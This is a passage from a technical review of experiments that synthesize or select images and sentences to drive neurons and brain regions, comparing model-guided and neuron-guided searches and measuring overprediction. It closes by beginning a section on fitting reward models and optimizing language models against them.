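Larger pretrained networks have not removed the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar images. Madan and colleagues tested several networks trained on hundreds of millions or billions of images, and these lost accuracy too. Ren and Bashivan found that, for both naturalistic and synthetic stimuli, networks trained on ImageNet, with about a million images, predicted V4 responses better than networks of the same design trained on 400 million captioned images or 3.5 billion Instagram images.

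One reason, according to the regression account, is that the readout's weights come from only the few hundred or few thousand images the monkey sees, however many images the network has learned from. Madan and colleagues point out that their test photographs probably resembled the networks' training images, which also suggests that much of the failure comes from the readout.

Of 38 networks, the five that best predicted responses to Ren and Bashivan's synthetic images had all undergone adversarial training. However, accuracy was highest at an intermediate strength of this training, and across all the networks the degree of robustness did not predict the score on synthetic images.

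More recordings should help because they reduce the error in every weight. In the two-feature example, ten times as many photographs would cut the typical error in the second weight from 3 to 0.95. The correlation on photographs would rise only from 0.96 to 0.996, and noise in the recordings could easily hide that gain. But the actual effect of a step of length 1 would more than double, from 0.32 to 0.73. Models with correlations near the maximum can therefore look equally accurate but differ greatly in how well they control the neuron.

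Varying the stimuli more would require fewer images than adding photographs. To cut the error from 3 to 0.3, an experimenter could show 10,000 photographs instead of 100, or show 100 specially made images in which the second feature varies as much as the first. In practice, it is hard to know which of thousands of weak directions to vary.

The largest models of mouse visual cortex combine both approaches. In *OmniMouse*, Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) trained models on recordings of more than 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice. The mice watched movies and photographs, as well as Gabor patterns, noise, moving dots and images synthesized with earlier models. Accuracy kept improving with more data, but the benefit of making the model larger soon leveled off. Willeke and colleagues conclude that models of the brain are still short of data, even for an animal with a relatively simple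 visual system.

*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model trained on a large set of recordings also predicted responses to kinds of stimuli it had not been trained on. (This is a different Wang from the one behind the regression account.) The result is more hopeful than Madan's, but new types of stimuli are still an easier test than stimuli chosen to maximize the model's predictions. In macaques, networks that predicted responses to photographs about equally well differed sharply in how well the images they generated controlled neural activity. Comparing models trained on small and large sets of mouse recordings in the same way would measure how much the extra data improves control.

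## Searching with the neuron's own responses instead of a model

Experimenters can also avoid a surrogate's errors by searching with the neuron's own responses. They show the animal a few dozen pictures, count the spikes each one evokes, and use the counts to choose the next few dozen. Because no model predicts the responses, this method helps separate the problems that surrogates cause from the problems that any search would have.

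Gradient-based synthesis is impossible here because nobody can calculate how a real neuron's firing would change if one pixel became brighter. Experimenters instead use an evolutionary algorithm, which needs only a score for each picture. It favors the highest-scoring pictures, varies them at random and scores the results. Random changes to pixels would mostly produce speckle, so the algorithm varies the codes of an image generator. The generator serves as a naturalness constraint, as it does in some model-guided searches.

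### Evolving pictures for neurons in IT

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, applied this method to IT in six macaques. Their generator made color pictures from codes of 4,096 numbers. Each experiment began with 40 codes that produced gray textures, then repeated these steps:

1. The monkey sees each of the 40 pictures once, for a tenth of a second, while an electrode records the response.
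2. The algorithm keeps the ten codes whose pictures evoked the highest firing rates.
3. It makes 30 new codes by mixing pairs of the current ones, choosing high scorers more often as parents, and then randomly alters about a quarter of the numbers in each.

This continued for up to 250 generations over one to three hours. The monkey also saw reference images, such as photographs of faces and places, mixed in with the evolving ones.

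Responses to the evolving pictures rose significantly in 45 of 46 experiments. In 25 experiments, the strongest response to an evolved picture differed significantly from the strongest response to a reference image, and the response to the evolved picture was higher in 24 of those. This comparison somewhat favors the evolved pictures because it uses single presentations. The late generations consist almost entirely of strong stimuli, so they have many more chances to produce a high response by chance than the few best reference images do.

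A retest of one neuron avoided this problem. Two days after the search, the team measured its responses to 2,550 natural images and the best evolved picture from each generation, presenting each at least ten times. The evolved pictures from late generations still evoked the strongest responses. At another site, a photograph of an animal-care worker in a mask and gown evoked four more spikes per second than the best evolved picture. A larger image set might well contain photographs that evoke stronger responses in both cases than the ones tested.

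In *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021) set a harder test by choosing reference images that already drove each site strongly. They ran about 250 searches in two monkeys. The final pictures evoked significantly stronger responses than the reference images in 97% and 89% of searches at the border of V1 and V2, 79% and 67% in V4, and 61% and 55% in IT.

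### Noise is harder to exploit than model error

A model-guided search scores an image x by its predicted response, which is the true average response plus the model's error:

f̂(x) = f(x) + e(x)

A neuron-guided search scores it by a measured response:

y = f(x) + ε

The error e(x) is the same every time the search evaluates x, so the search can move toward images with larger errors. The noise ε changes with every presentation, so the search cannot optimize for it.

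If each of the 40 pictures in a generation evokes an average of 50 spikes per second, and single responses vary with a standard deviation of 15, the highest score will be about 82 by luck alone. The picture that got it will still average 50 when the monkey sees it again. The algorithm used by Ponce and colleagues shows the ten best pictures again in the next generation, so a picture that scored well by luck will probably drop out. The optimizer's curse still inflates the winning score, so experimenters need new presentations of the final picture to measure how strongly it drives the neuron.

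Noise also slows the search, because the algorithm selects some pictures that drew strong responses only by chance. Xiao (2023) tested this on artificial neurons with simulated noise in a doctoral dissertation, *Seeing Context*, and found that performance declined gradually as noise increased.

Adaptation is a different problem because it changes f itself. Neurons often respond less to things the animal has seen repeatedly. In Rose and colleagues' experiments, the median response to the fixed reference images fell by 2 to 7 spikes per second during a session, depending on the monkey and area. This makes the reference images slightly easier to beat. Adaptation could also reduce responses to the best evolved pictures, since late generations look much alike. However, Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, found little adaptation when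 they repeated one image more than 50 times in each of 37 sessions. Only three sites showed a significant trend, and in all three the response rose slightly.

### The same neurons with two generators

A search without a surrogate still depends on the generator, which determines what pictures the search can reach. Wang and Ponce measured the generator's effect by running two searches at once for the same site, each with a different generator.

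One was DeePSim, the generator from the 2019 experiments, which tends to produce textures and fragments of objects. The other was BigGAN, which produces realistic pictures of whole objects from a code of 256 numbers. On a standard measure of how much a set of images differs statistically from photographs, BigGAN scored about 10, DeePSim 197 and white noise 416. But DeePSim is more flexible. When Wang and Ponce tried to reproduce random photographs with each generator, DeePSim came much closer, while BigGAN tended to produce an object whatever the target was.

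The analysis covered 154 paired searches in two monkeys, in V1, V4 and the posterior part of IT (PIT). In each pair, the monkey saw pictures from both searches in random order, so drift in the recording affected both equally. Both searches used the same evolutionary algorithm, which draws new codes around a central one and moves the center toward those that scored best. A search counted as successful if the firing rate rose significantly above its level in the first two generations.

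| Area | Paired searches | Successes with DeePSim | Successes with BigGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| V4 | 38 | 37 | 20 |
| PIT | 106 | 67 | 65 |

The final firing rates followed the same pattern. Wang and Ponce express them as a fraction of the highest average rate that any generation of pictures evoked in the session. In the 24 V4 sessions where both searches succeeded by a more lenient criterion, the rates were 0.90 for DeePSim and 0.78 for BigGAN. In the 61 such PIT sessions, both were 0.82. Both searches met this criterion in only two of the ten V1 sessions, but across all ten, the final DeePSim pictures evoked significantly stronger responses than the final BigGAN pictures.

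The V1 result shows that a search can fail even without a surrogate. BigGAN's pictures contain edges, and its first generation evoked stronger responses in V1 than DeePSim's did, but the search probably had trouble improving on them. A V1 neuron responds to a small patch of the picture, and a small change to a BigGAN code alters a whole object, which may change that patch erratically. Wang and Ponce likewise argue that a search succeeds when the neuron's response varies smoothly with the generator's code. In PIT, BigGAN kept up with DeePSim and reached 80% of its final gain sooner, in about 18 generations compared with 22. This counts against another explanation they considered, that BigGAN is harder to search whatever the area. The two generators differ in architecture, training and code, so the experiment can't show which difference matters.

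Pictures from the two generators usually looked different overall, even when they drove a PIT site equally well. Wang and Ponce argue that the pictures share small local features, such as a curved edge that appears as a bird's neck in one picture and alone in the other. The statistical evidence supports this only weakly. On one measure of image similarity, pairs made for the same site averaged 0.414, compared with 0.397 for pairs made for different sites. The timing of responses in PIT also differed, with the DeePSim pictures evoking more firing between 50 and 90 milliseconds after they appeared and the BigGAN pictures evoking more from 110 milliseconds onward.

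When Wang and Ponce ran the searches on units in convolutional networks instead of neurons, DeePSim pictures produced higher activations in every layer they tested. An encoding model built from such units might therefore wrongly predict that PIT neurons respond more strongly to textures.

To see whether the BigGAN searches had reached a peak, the team varied the final code in 10 to 20 directions and measured the response along each. After searches that had strongly raised the firing rate, 52% of the directions that affected the response showed a peak in the middle of the range, and 12% showed a steady slope. After weaker searches, the figures were 25% and 36%. Many of the weaker searches had therefore stopped before reaching a peak, and the same generator could still have produced images that raised the response further.

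### Comparing the two kinds of search directly

Ponce and colleagues compared neuron-guided evolutionary search with model-guided search at two sites in one monkey. They used AlexNet features to fit encoding models to the sites' responses to natural images, and optimized pictures with these models in three ways. The first changed pixels freely, the second shifted the image slightly at each step to discourage fine speckle, and the third searched the codes of the same generator that the evolutionary search used. They showed all the pictures to the monkey, 25 to 36 times each.

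The evolved pictures evoked the strongest responses. According to Xiao, the models sometimes predicted more than 1,000 spikes per second for the freely optimized pictures, five times the highest response anyone had observed there. Yet these pictures evoked the weakest responses of all the synthetic ones. Pictures optimized through the generator evoked responses about as strong as the best natural images did. The generator therefore removed much, but not all, of the problem. The remaining gap between its optimized pictures and the evolved ones probably reflects the models' errors, since both searches could reach the same pictures.

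The models overpredicted responses to their own pictures and underpredicted responses to the evolved ones. Ponce and colleagues conclude that the evolved pictures contain features to which the models did not generalize. Selection could also produce some of the underprediction, because even a perfectly calibrated model underpredicts images chosen for their high true responses. If true responses follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a calibrated model explains half their variance, then images with a true response of 4 will have an average prediction of 2.

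Xiao later ran a larger comparison with Pouya Bashivan, who had led the 2019 model-guided experiment in V4. It covered 50 sessions in two monkeys, and both methods used the same number of presentations. In 13 sessions, the encoding model predicted responses to held-out images too poorly to be used. In the other 37, the evolved picture beat the model's picture 22 times. This is weak evidence that evolving pictures works better, since two equally good methods would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. Evolved pictures beat the best reference image in 14 of 50 sessions, and model-guided pictures did so in 3 of 37.

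The clearest advantage of the neuron-guided search was that it didn't need an accurate model first. The two methods also searched under different constraints, because only the neuron-guided search used the generator. The model-guided search took its features from a pretrained ResNet-101, and the dissertation contains no mention of adversarial training, which greatly improved control in the later macaque experiments. A model-guided search that used a robust model and the same generator would be a stronger competitor.

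The number of neurons mainly determines which method needs fewer presentations. Xiao estimates that a search of 8,000 presentations takes 40 minutes of viewing. The PIT searches by Wang and Ponce took 550 to 880 presentations (22 generations of 25 to 40 pictures). For a single site, that is fewer than the thousands of images researchers usually show before fitting an encoding model, and the experimenter has measured the responses to the pictures by the end of the search.

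But each search finds images for only one site, or for the average response of a group. In the mouse experiments of 2019, about 6,000 presentations were enough to model every recorded neuron at once. Evolving an image for each of the 150 neurons tested per mouse would take 75,000 presentations, even at 500 per neuron. Researchers can also reuse a fitted model for a new purpose, such as finding 20 different images that all drive a neuron, without another long recording, whereas they have to start a neuron-guided search again.

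### Strong responses to pictures unlike any photograph

Neuron-guided searches also test whether unnatural images are inherently bad stimuli. In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) evolved pictures for face-selective neurons in IT. The pictures drove these neurons about as strongly as real faces did. One neuron responded more strongly to its evolved pictures, firing 64 spikes per second above its background rate, compared with 26 for human faces and 18 for monkey faces.

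People did not see faces in most of these pictures. Asked for a one-word description, they answered "monkey" 14% of the time and "face" only 4%. In a separate test, Xiao reports, they rated the pictures' resemblance to a face at an average of 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, and photographs of human faces at 4.8. The generator's style doesn't explain this, because people still recognized real faces after the team redrew them with the same generator.

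An image can therefore be very unlike any photograph and still drive a neuron strongly. So strangeness alone doesn't explain the failures of model-guided search, such as the synthesized V4 images that fell far short of their predicted responses. A neuron-guided search also produces strange images, but it measures the neuron's response at every step and abandons changes that don't increase it.

A naturalness constraint can also be too strict. BigGAN's images were statistically much closer to photographs than DeePSim's, but restricting the search to them lowered the final response in V4 by about an eighth and caused all ten V1 searches to fail.

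## Human brains: images and sentences chosen to drive a region

Experiments on people mostly use functional MRI, which is too slow to guide a search picture by picture, the way neuron recordings did in macaques. Researchers instead search with an encoding model and scan people afterwards. Each voxel pools activity from a huge number of neurons, and many studies average over a whole region, so the measured effects are much smaller than for single neurons. Several of the studies also fit the model to some people and test the stimuli on others. A stimulus can then fail because the new person's brain is different, even if the model was right about the people it was fitted to.

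### Images for face, body and word regions

Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023), in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, targeted three regions of visual cortex that respond most strongly to faces, bodies and written words respectively. They used AlexNet features to fit an encoding model to existing recordings from each of eight people, who had each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. They then averaged the eight models' predictions to get a group model.

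For each region, they ran 72,000 photographs through the group model. They kept the 40 with the highest predicted responses and the 40 with predictions closest to average. They also used a version of the BigGAN generator to make 40 images with high predicted responses and 40 with average ones. Six new people viewed all 480 images in the scanner.

The images with high predicted responses evoked stronger responses than the average ones in all three regions, for both photographs and generated images. But this is an easy test to pass, because neuroscientists identified these regions by their preferences for faces, bodies and words. A model that had learned only these preferences could still pick 40 faces that evoke stronger responses than 40 average images. Comparing the faces with the highest predicted responses to randomly chosen faces would show whether the model had learned more than a region's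 preference for faces.

Comparing the two sets of high-response images is more informative, because the best 40 of 72,000 photographs are a strong baseline. The generated images and the photographs drove the face and body regions equally well, but the photographs drove the word region more strongly. The generator could not draw readable text. Its images for the word region showed speedometers, bottles and watches with illegible markings, while the best photographs included road signs. As in the macaque experiments with BigGAN, the generator prevented the search from reaching the stimuli that would have worked best.

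Cowley and colleagues found a similar tie in V4, although their models had predicted a large advantage for the synthesized images. Gu and colleagues report the measured responses in standardized units and their model's accuracy as a correlation. Neither measure shows whether the generated images produced weaker responses than the model predicted.

### Does a more accurate model give better control?

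Gu's team also found that the advantage of high-response images over average ones was larger where the model was more accurate. They conclude that more accurate encoding models give more precise control. This seems to conflict with the macaque experiments of Prince and colleagues, in which equally accurate models differed greatly in how much control they gave.

However, the human study compared people and regions, not competing models. All six people saw images chosen with the same group model, so within a region, accuracy varied only because of differences between the people and their scans. A noisy scan lowers the correlation between predicted and measured responses. It also shrinks the advantage of the high-response images, because the team measured that advantage in standard deviations of the responses. Prediction accuracy and the size of the advantage would therefore be correlated across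 people even if the model were equally good for everyone.

The two measures also overlap, because the team calculated accuracy on the same images they used to measure the advantage. Suppose that half the images have high predictions and half have average ones, and that the model can't distinguish the images within each half. If the mean responses to the two halves differ by d standard deviations, the correlation between predicted and measured responses is

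r = d / √(d² + 4)

An advantage of 0.5 gives a correlation of 0.24, and an advantage of 1 gives 0.45. The real calculation also included images made for the other two regions, which weakens this link but doesn't remove it. Testing whether accuracy improves control would require measuring accuracy on separate photographs and comparing several models in the same people.

### Images made for one person

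The same image often evoked different responses in different people. The correlation between any two of the six participants' responses across images ranged from 0 to 0.35. Gu and colleagues therefore built a model for each person for a second session. They had too little data to fit each model from scratch, so they used a weighted sum of the eight original models' predictions and fitted the weights to that person's responses to 384 images from the first session.

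They used the personal models to choose photographs and generate images for the first part of the fusiform face area (FFA1). Each person also saw images made for the other five people and images from the group model. The table shows, in standardized units, how much more strongly each face region responded to the generated personal images than to the generated alternatives. An asterisk marks a difference that remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons within the region.

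| Face region, from early to late in processing | Advantage over group images | Advantage over other people's images |
|---|---|---|
| Occipital face area | −0.016 | 0.019 |
| FFA1 (the target) | −0.002 | 0.074 |
| FFA2 | 0.076 | 0.112* |
| Medial temporal face area | 0.214* | 0.179* |
| Anterior temporal face area | 0.122 | 0.134* |

Personalization made no detectable difference in the target region. It helped in later regions, possibly because people differ more there, as Gu and colleagues suggest, but the trend from early to late regions was not significant (p ≈ 0.10). Personalized photographs had no significant advantage in any region, and in the anterior temporal area they did worse than the group's photographs.

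The result in FFA1 may have been weak because the personal models could only reweight the eight original ones. If a person's face area had a preference that none of the eight captured, no set of weights could add it. The 384 images were also an unusual sample, because all of them were chosen for high or average responses predicted by the group model. Half were generated, and the ones chosen for high responses mostly showed faces, bodies or text.

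### Images compared only with each other

Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, made images without a generator. They fitted a ridge regression to brain responses to two hours of movie clips, using about 78,000 features from 21 layers of Inception V3, a network trained to name objects. Starting from plain gray, they optimized each image for 2,500 rounds. To discourage fine speckle, they adjusted the strengths of the image's wave patterns instead of its pixels, and cropped and rotated the image slightly at random in each round.

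The researchers made images for five regions: V3 (an early visual area), the lateral occipital area (LO), and areas that prefer faces, bodies and scenes. Before optimizing, they rescaled each region's weights and subtracted the average across all five. They were therefore optimizing for what distinguished each region from the others, rather than for its strongest possible response.

Two people viewed images made with models of their own brains. In each person, four of the five regions responded most strongly to the images made for that region, where chance would predict about one. The advantage was statistically significant in the first person's face, body and scene areas, but only in the second person's face area. The researchers also made images from predictions averaged over four people and showed them to four others. In that experiment, the advantage was significant in V3 and the body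 and face areas.

These results show that the images were selective and that some of the selectivity carries over to new people, but not that the images were strong stimuli. Shinkle and Lescroart report no responses to natural images for comparison, so an ordinary photograph of a face might have driven the face area more strongly than the optimized image did. The results also can't show whether the model overpredicted responses, because the search maximized a difference between rescaled sets of weights, not a predicted response in the units of the scan, and the paper doesn't compare measured responses with predicted ones.

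Margaret Henderson and colleagues included natural images in a study of 12 new people, described in an abstract in the Vision Sciences Society's *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2* (2026). Their method, BrainDiVE, uses a diffusion model, which produces a picture by gradually removing noise from a random image. At each step, the gradient of an encoding model pushes the picture toward a higher predicted response in the target region, while the diffusion model keeps it looking like a photograph.

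The generated images gave significantly higher measures of category selectivity than natural images did. They also activated two neighboring face areas differently, which is harder than activating both, since any picture of a face can do that. The abstract contains no effect sizes or predicted responses. Selectivity usually means the difference between a region's response to its preferred category and its response to others, so it could have risen because the generated faces drove the face area harder than photographed faces did, or because the other generated images drove it less, for example if they contained no people in the background. Synthesis would have found stronger stimuli than photographs only in the first case.

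### Two kinds of adversarial image

Images optimized for another purpose can also test an encoding model. For *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021) scanned three people, one of them an author, while they viewed images that fool AlexNet. The experiment used 40 photographs and two altered counterparts of each.

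To make the first kind of altered image, the researchers started from the average of all the photographs in ImageNet and followed the gradient until AlexNet assigned the image the original photograph's label with over 99% confidence, though people saw only noise. For the second kind, they repeatedly added a little random noise to the photograph, keeping each change only if it raised AlexNet's probability for a chosen wrong label. They stopped when this probability passed 50%, at which point AlexNet labeled the image a bird but people still saw a dog.

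Encoding models fitted to the ordinary photographs also predicted brain responses to the subtly altered photographs, but not to the noise images. Responses in early visual areas followed the same pattern, and the altered photographs evoked activity similar to that evoked by the originals.

The success is less impressive because each altered photograph was a near copy of one of the 40 originals. If the brain responds almost identically to both, the model only needs to keep its predictions nearly the same when the noise is added. The failure is more informative. The errors arose because the noise images were very unlike photographs, not because of the optimizer's curse, since nobody had searched for images with high predicted brain responses.

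### Sentences that drive the language network

In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) applied the closed-loop method to language. They targeted the average response of the language network, a set of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond to language in any form. They located the network separately in each person by finding the voxels that responded more to sentences than to lists of made-up words.

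Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in the scanner. The team fitted a ridge regression to predict their average response to each sentence from 1,600 activations in a middle layer of GPT2-XL, an early OpenAI language model. On held-out sentences, the predictions correlated with the measured responses at 0.38, with a noise ceiling of 0.56.

The team then ran about 1.8 million sentences from nine text collections through the model. They kept the 250 with the highest predicted responses ("drive" sentences, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will") and the 250 with the lowest ("suppress" sentences, such as "We were sitting on the couch"). New participants read both kinds mixed with ordinary sentences from the original set.

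| Test | New participants | Drive sentences, compared with ordinary ones | Suppress sentences, compared with ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences in random order | 3 | 85.7% higher | 97.5% lower |
| Blocks of five sentences of one kind | 4 | 12.9% higher | 56.6% lower |

The order was the same in both tests, which is good evidence that the method works in new people. The size of the effect is less certain. Each percentage is a change relative to the response to ordinary sentences, so the same absolute difference gives a larger percentage when that response is smaller. In standardized units, responses in the first test were 0.27 higher for drive sentences than for ordinary sentences, and 0.29 lower for suppress sentences.

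Tuckute and colleagues report that the pattern did not appear everywhere in the brain. This suggests that odd sentences don't just make people pay more attention, since that would probably raise activity in many parts of the brain.

### How large was the overprediction?

Predicted and measured responses correlated at 0.43 across all 1,500 sentences in the first test, and at 0.30 across the ordinary sentences alone. To estimate how high these correlations could be with a perfect model, the team treated its model's predictions as the true responses and added noise that matched the differences between participants. The simulated correlations were 0.62 for all sentences and 0.39 for the ordinary ones.

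The simulation also allows a rough estimate of overprediction, which the correlation alone does not. Suppose the true response moves by only a fraction b of the predicted amount. Then

r² = b²S / (b²S + N)

where S is the variance of the predictions and N is the variance of the noise. In the simulation b was 1 and r was 0.62, so S must be about 0.62 times N. With the same S and N, a correlation of 0.43 requires a b of about 0.60.

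Other errors in the model would also lower the correlation, so b would have to exceed 0.60 to produce the same 0.43. If the simulated noise was realistic, then, responses moved at least 60% as far as predicted, and the model overstated the differences between sentences by a factor of at most about 1.7. This overstatement is mild compared with that for the synthesized images in V4. The search could only choose among sentences that people had written.

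The team also used gradients to modify random sentences until their predicted responses were very high or very low, and tested the results on two more people. The modified drive sentences raised responses by 57% relative to ordinary ones, but the modified suppress sentences did not lower them. Tuckute and colleagues say the likely reason is that many of the modified sentences resembled lists of words, while the model had been fitted only to sentences. With so few participants, the difference between this 57% and the 85.7% for existing sentences means little, but suppression clearly worked only with existing sentences.

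### Which sentences worked

To find out what the effective sentences had in common, Tuckute's team recruited 3,600 people online to rate them on properties such as grammar, plausibility and how easy they were to picture. The team also used GPT2-XL to calculate how improbable each sentence was.

Sentences evoked stronger responses when they were improbable or when people judged them uncommon. Among the ordinary sentences, perceived frequency had the strongest relationship with the response (−0.41). Sentences that were easy to picture evoked weaker responses (−0.30), as did positive sentences, though the effect was smaller. Whether a sentence was exciting made no detectable difference, nor did whether it concerned someone's thoughts, once the team accounted for improbability.

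Improbability only partly explained the responses. Encoding models with improbability as their only feature predicted responses much less well than the full model did.

Responses were strongest for sentences in the middle of the scales for grammar and plausibility, and weaker both for ordinary, well-formed sentences and for near-gibberish. Tuckute and colleagues suggest that a string of words must be enough like language to engage the network at all, and that the response then grows with the effort of processing it.

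A peak like this can mislead any search. If most of the sentences used for fitting lie on the well-formed side of the peak, a model can learn that worse grammar means a stronger response, which is correct for those sentences. A search that continues in the same direction passes the peak and ends in word salad, where the real response falls while the predicted response may keep rising. The text collections limited how far the search could go because they contain few completely nonsensical sentences.

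### Stories written to order

Generated text does not have to be nonsense. Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, used a language model to write fluent stories aimed at single voxels. They had fitted encoding models to three people who had each listened to about 20 hours of spoken stories. For each voxel, the procedure was as follows:

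1. Run every phrase of one to three words from the stories through the encoding model and keep those with the highest predictions.
2. Ask GPT-4 what the phrases have in common, which gives a short explanation such as "food preparation".
3. Have GPT-4 write a story in which each paragraph centers on a different voxel's explanation.
4. Show the story to the same person in the scanner, and compare the voxel's response during its own paragraph with its response during the others.

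The team chose 17 voxels in each of three people, all with accurate models and varied explanations. Of the 51 voxels, 41 responded more strongly to the paragraphs written for them. Averaged across all 51, responses to those paragraphs were 0.198 standard deviations stronger, and the difference was statistically significant in each person.

Antonello and colleagues also report predicted responses for one of the three people, who read six stories. The model overpredicted the advantage of the matching paragraph for all 17 voxels. It predicted an average advantage of 1.49σ, but the measured average was 0.26σ. The table shows some of these voxels.

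| Explanation | Predicted advantage | Measured advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 3.43σ | 0.79σ |
| Time | 2.25σ | 0.16σ |
| Locations | 1.90σ | 0.46σ |
| Food preparation | 1.61σ | 0.60σ |
| Surprise | 1.38σ | −0.14σ |
| Birthdays | 0.77σ | 0.26σ |
| Death | 0.33σ | 0.06σ |

The model predicted which voxels would show larger advantages much better than it predicted the sizes of those advantages. Predicted and measured advantages correlated at 0.67 across one person's 17 voxels. The IT model of Gaziv and colleagues also ranked its targets fairly well and exaggerated the effects. Across all three people, the correlation averaged only 0.19, but the other two had read only two stories each, which makes their measurements noisier.

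The paper compares the measured effects with an estimated ceiling, which makes them look better. At one setting, the measured effect is 0.26σ, about half the ceiling of 0.53σ. But the team calculated the ceiling by capping extreme predictions and then multiplying by the model's noise-corrected accuracy on the new stories. A less accurate model therefore gets a lower ceiling, which makes its shortfall look smaller. The relevant comparison for judging how far to trust the original forecast is between the predicted 1.49σ and the measured 0.26σ.

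### Why fluent stories still fell short

These stories read like ordinary prose and had not been optimized word by word. The overprediction probably comes from their density. A paragraph about measurements contains far more numbers and units than a spoken story normally does, and a linear model adds up the contribution of every one. Some predictions for individual moments exceeded 10σ, although the strongest responses in a scanning session are around 4σ.

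Impossible values like these explain only part of the gap. When the team capped predictions at 4σ, the average predicted advantage fell from 1.49σ to 1.33σ. With a cap of 2σ, which only about 1% of real responses exceed, it was still 0.90σ, more than three times the measured advantage. The voxels' true limit could be lower than either cap, though, because most of the variance in a scan is noise. In these voxels, only about 15% of the variance was repeatable. If their responses level off well below 2σ, that limit could account for much more of the gap, as a maximum firing rate might in V4.

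Another possible explanation is that participants had listened to the original stories but read the new ones. The team tested this by playing spoken versions of five stories to the same person. The effects were slightly smaller, so the switch to reading doesn't seem to be the cause, although the computer-generated voice may have introduced another difference.

Disagreement between models was a useful warning of failure. The team fitted a second encoding model to each voxel, using features from a different language model, and measured how well the two models' predictions agreed across phrases. In all three people, voxels with higher agreement responded more strongly to the paragraphs meant to drive them. This supports checking one model's stimuli with another, even when both models are fitted to the same recordings.

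### Text that left the distribution

Antonello's team also tried to produce an arbitrary checkerboard pattern of high and low activity in prefrontal cortex. They treated the pattern as if it were a recorded brain response and used a decoding algorithm to find text that could have caused it. ChatGPT then tidied up the text, which was still rambling and hard to follow.

The text changed theme at the right times, according to the encoding model, but it did not reliably produce the checkerboard. The model's predictions were also far less accurate for this text than for the GPT-4 stories. The researchers think the text was too unlike the spoken stories used to fit the model, but they acknowledge that the brain may be unable to produce a checkerboard pattern. The lower accuracy supports the first explanation, since an impossible target wouldn't by itself make the model worse at predicting responses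 to the text.

A third method, steering, most resembled the gradient-based synthesis of images. As a language model wrote a story, the team pushed the model's internal activity in the direction that an encoding model associated with a stronger response. Pushing harder raised the predicted response up to a point, after which the text broke down and often repeated a single word. The team checked the stories with a separate encoding model based on a different language model. This second encoding model also predicted stronger responses to the steered text for one person but not for the other, which suggests that the other person's stories had exploited peculiarities of the first encoding model. Even for the first person, the predicted effect was smaller than for the GPT-4 stories.

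The plain stories could also separate regions with similar preferences. At first, three areas that respond to places each responded to the paragraphs written for the other two. The team then looked for explanations predicted to produce a high response in one area and low responses in the others. In one person, place names selectively drove one area and unappetizing foods drove another, but the attempt for the third area failed. In a second person, all three attempts succeeded. An experimenter would have been unlikely to propose unappetizing foods, which the search found, for a region known for scenes.

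### Optimized images that only models have scored

Some studies make images to drive a brain region and then check them only with encoding models. Jang and Kragel (2025) targeted the amygdala, a deep structure involved in emotion, in *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*. They used existing scans of 20 people watching the film *500 Days of Summer* and features from a network trained to recognize the emotional content of scenes. They then evolved images through a generator to maximize the predicted response of the whole amygdala, one of its parts, or one of two visual areas included for comparison.

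Jang and Kragel fed all 686 images back into the encoding models and tested whether those aimed at the amygdala, or at one of its parts, raised the predictions for that target more than the other images did. They describe this as an *in silico* experiment, meaning one run on a computer. No participant saw the optimized images.

Success in such a test mainly shows that the search worked. The test is a little harder because some of the encoding models came from people other than the one whose model guided the search. But all of them used features from the same network, so they could share its errors, much as the encoding models of Ono and colleagues shared errors across people.

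The models also left a lot of room for error. The correlation between predicted and measured amygdala responses averaged only about 0.05, or roughly 0.2% of the variance in the raw signal. The same method reached a correlation of about 0.22 in early visual cortex. The researchers compared the models' predictions with people's emotional ratings of ordinary photographs, but that tests the models only on natural images.

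In the same Vision Sciences Society session as the BrainDiVE study, Ruolin Wang and colleagues reported testing 126 encoding models of face, body and scene regions on eight fMRI datasets without refitting them. Models fitted to large collections of natural photographs transferred best to other datasets, but they did not predict responses to synthetic images. The models that predicted best also often failed to reproduce the findings of earlier experiments.

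Computer-only tests can still generate hypotheses with little effort. In another abstract from that session, Alessandro Gifford and colleagues present a library of ready-made encoding models and recommend following a large search on the computer with a small, targeted experiment on people.

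## Reward models under optimization

Developers of language models face the same problem as neuroscientists, but with human judgments instead of neural responses. They want answers that people would judge to be good, but training a language model takes far more judgments than people can supply. So they fit a reward model to a limited set of judgments and optimize the language model against its scores.

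### From comparisons to scores

A person reads a prompt x and two answers, y₁ and y₂, and picks the better one. The reward model r̂ is usually a language model whose final layer produces a single number instead of text. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 converts two scores into a probability:

P(person prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r̂(x, y₂) − r̂(x, y₁)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a response that leads by 2 points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores affect the fit, so a reward model has no natural zero and no unit comparable to spikes per second. Researchers have to rescale the scores before they can measure overprediction.

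The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, much as an experimenter screens a bank of photographs. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is closer to synthesizing an image, because it can produce answers that the original model would almost never have written.

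Researchers measure how far the optimization has gone with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where π₀(y) is the probability of answer y before optimization and π(y) is its probability afterwards. For best-of-n sampling, the usual formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. In reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, which discourages the model from drifting far from where it started.

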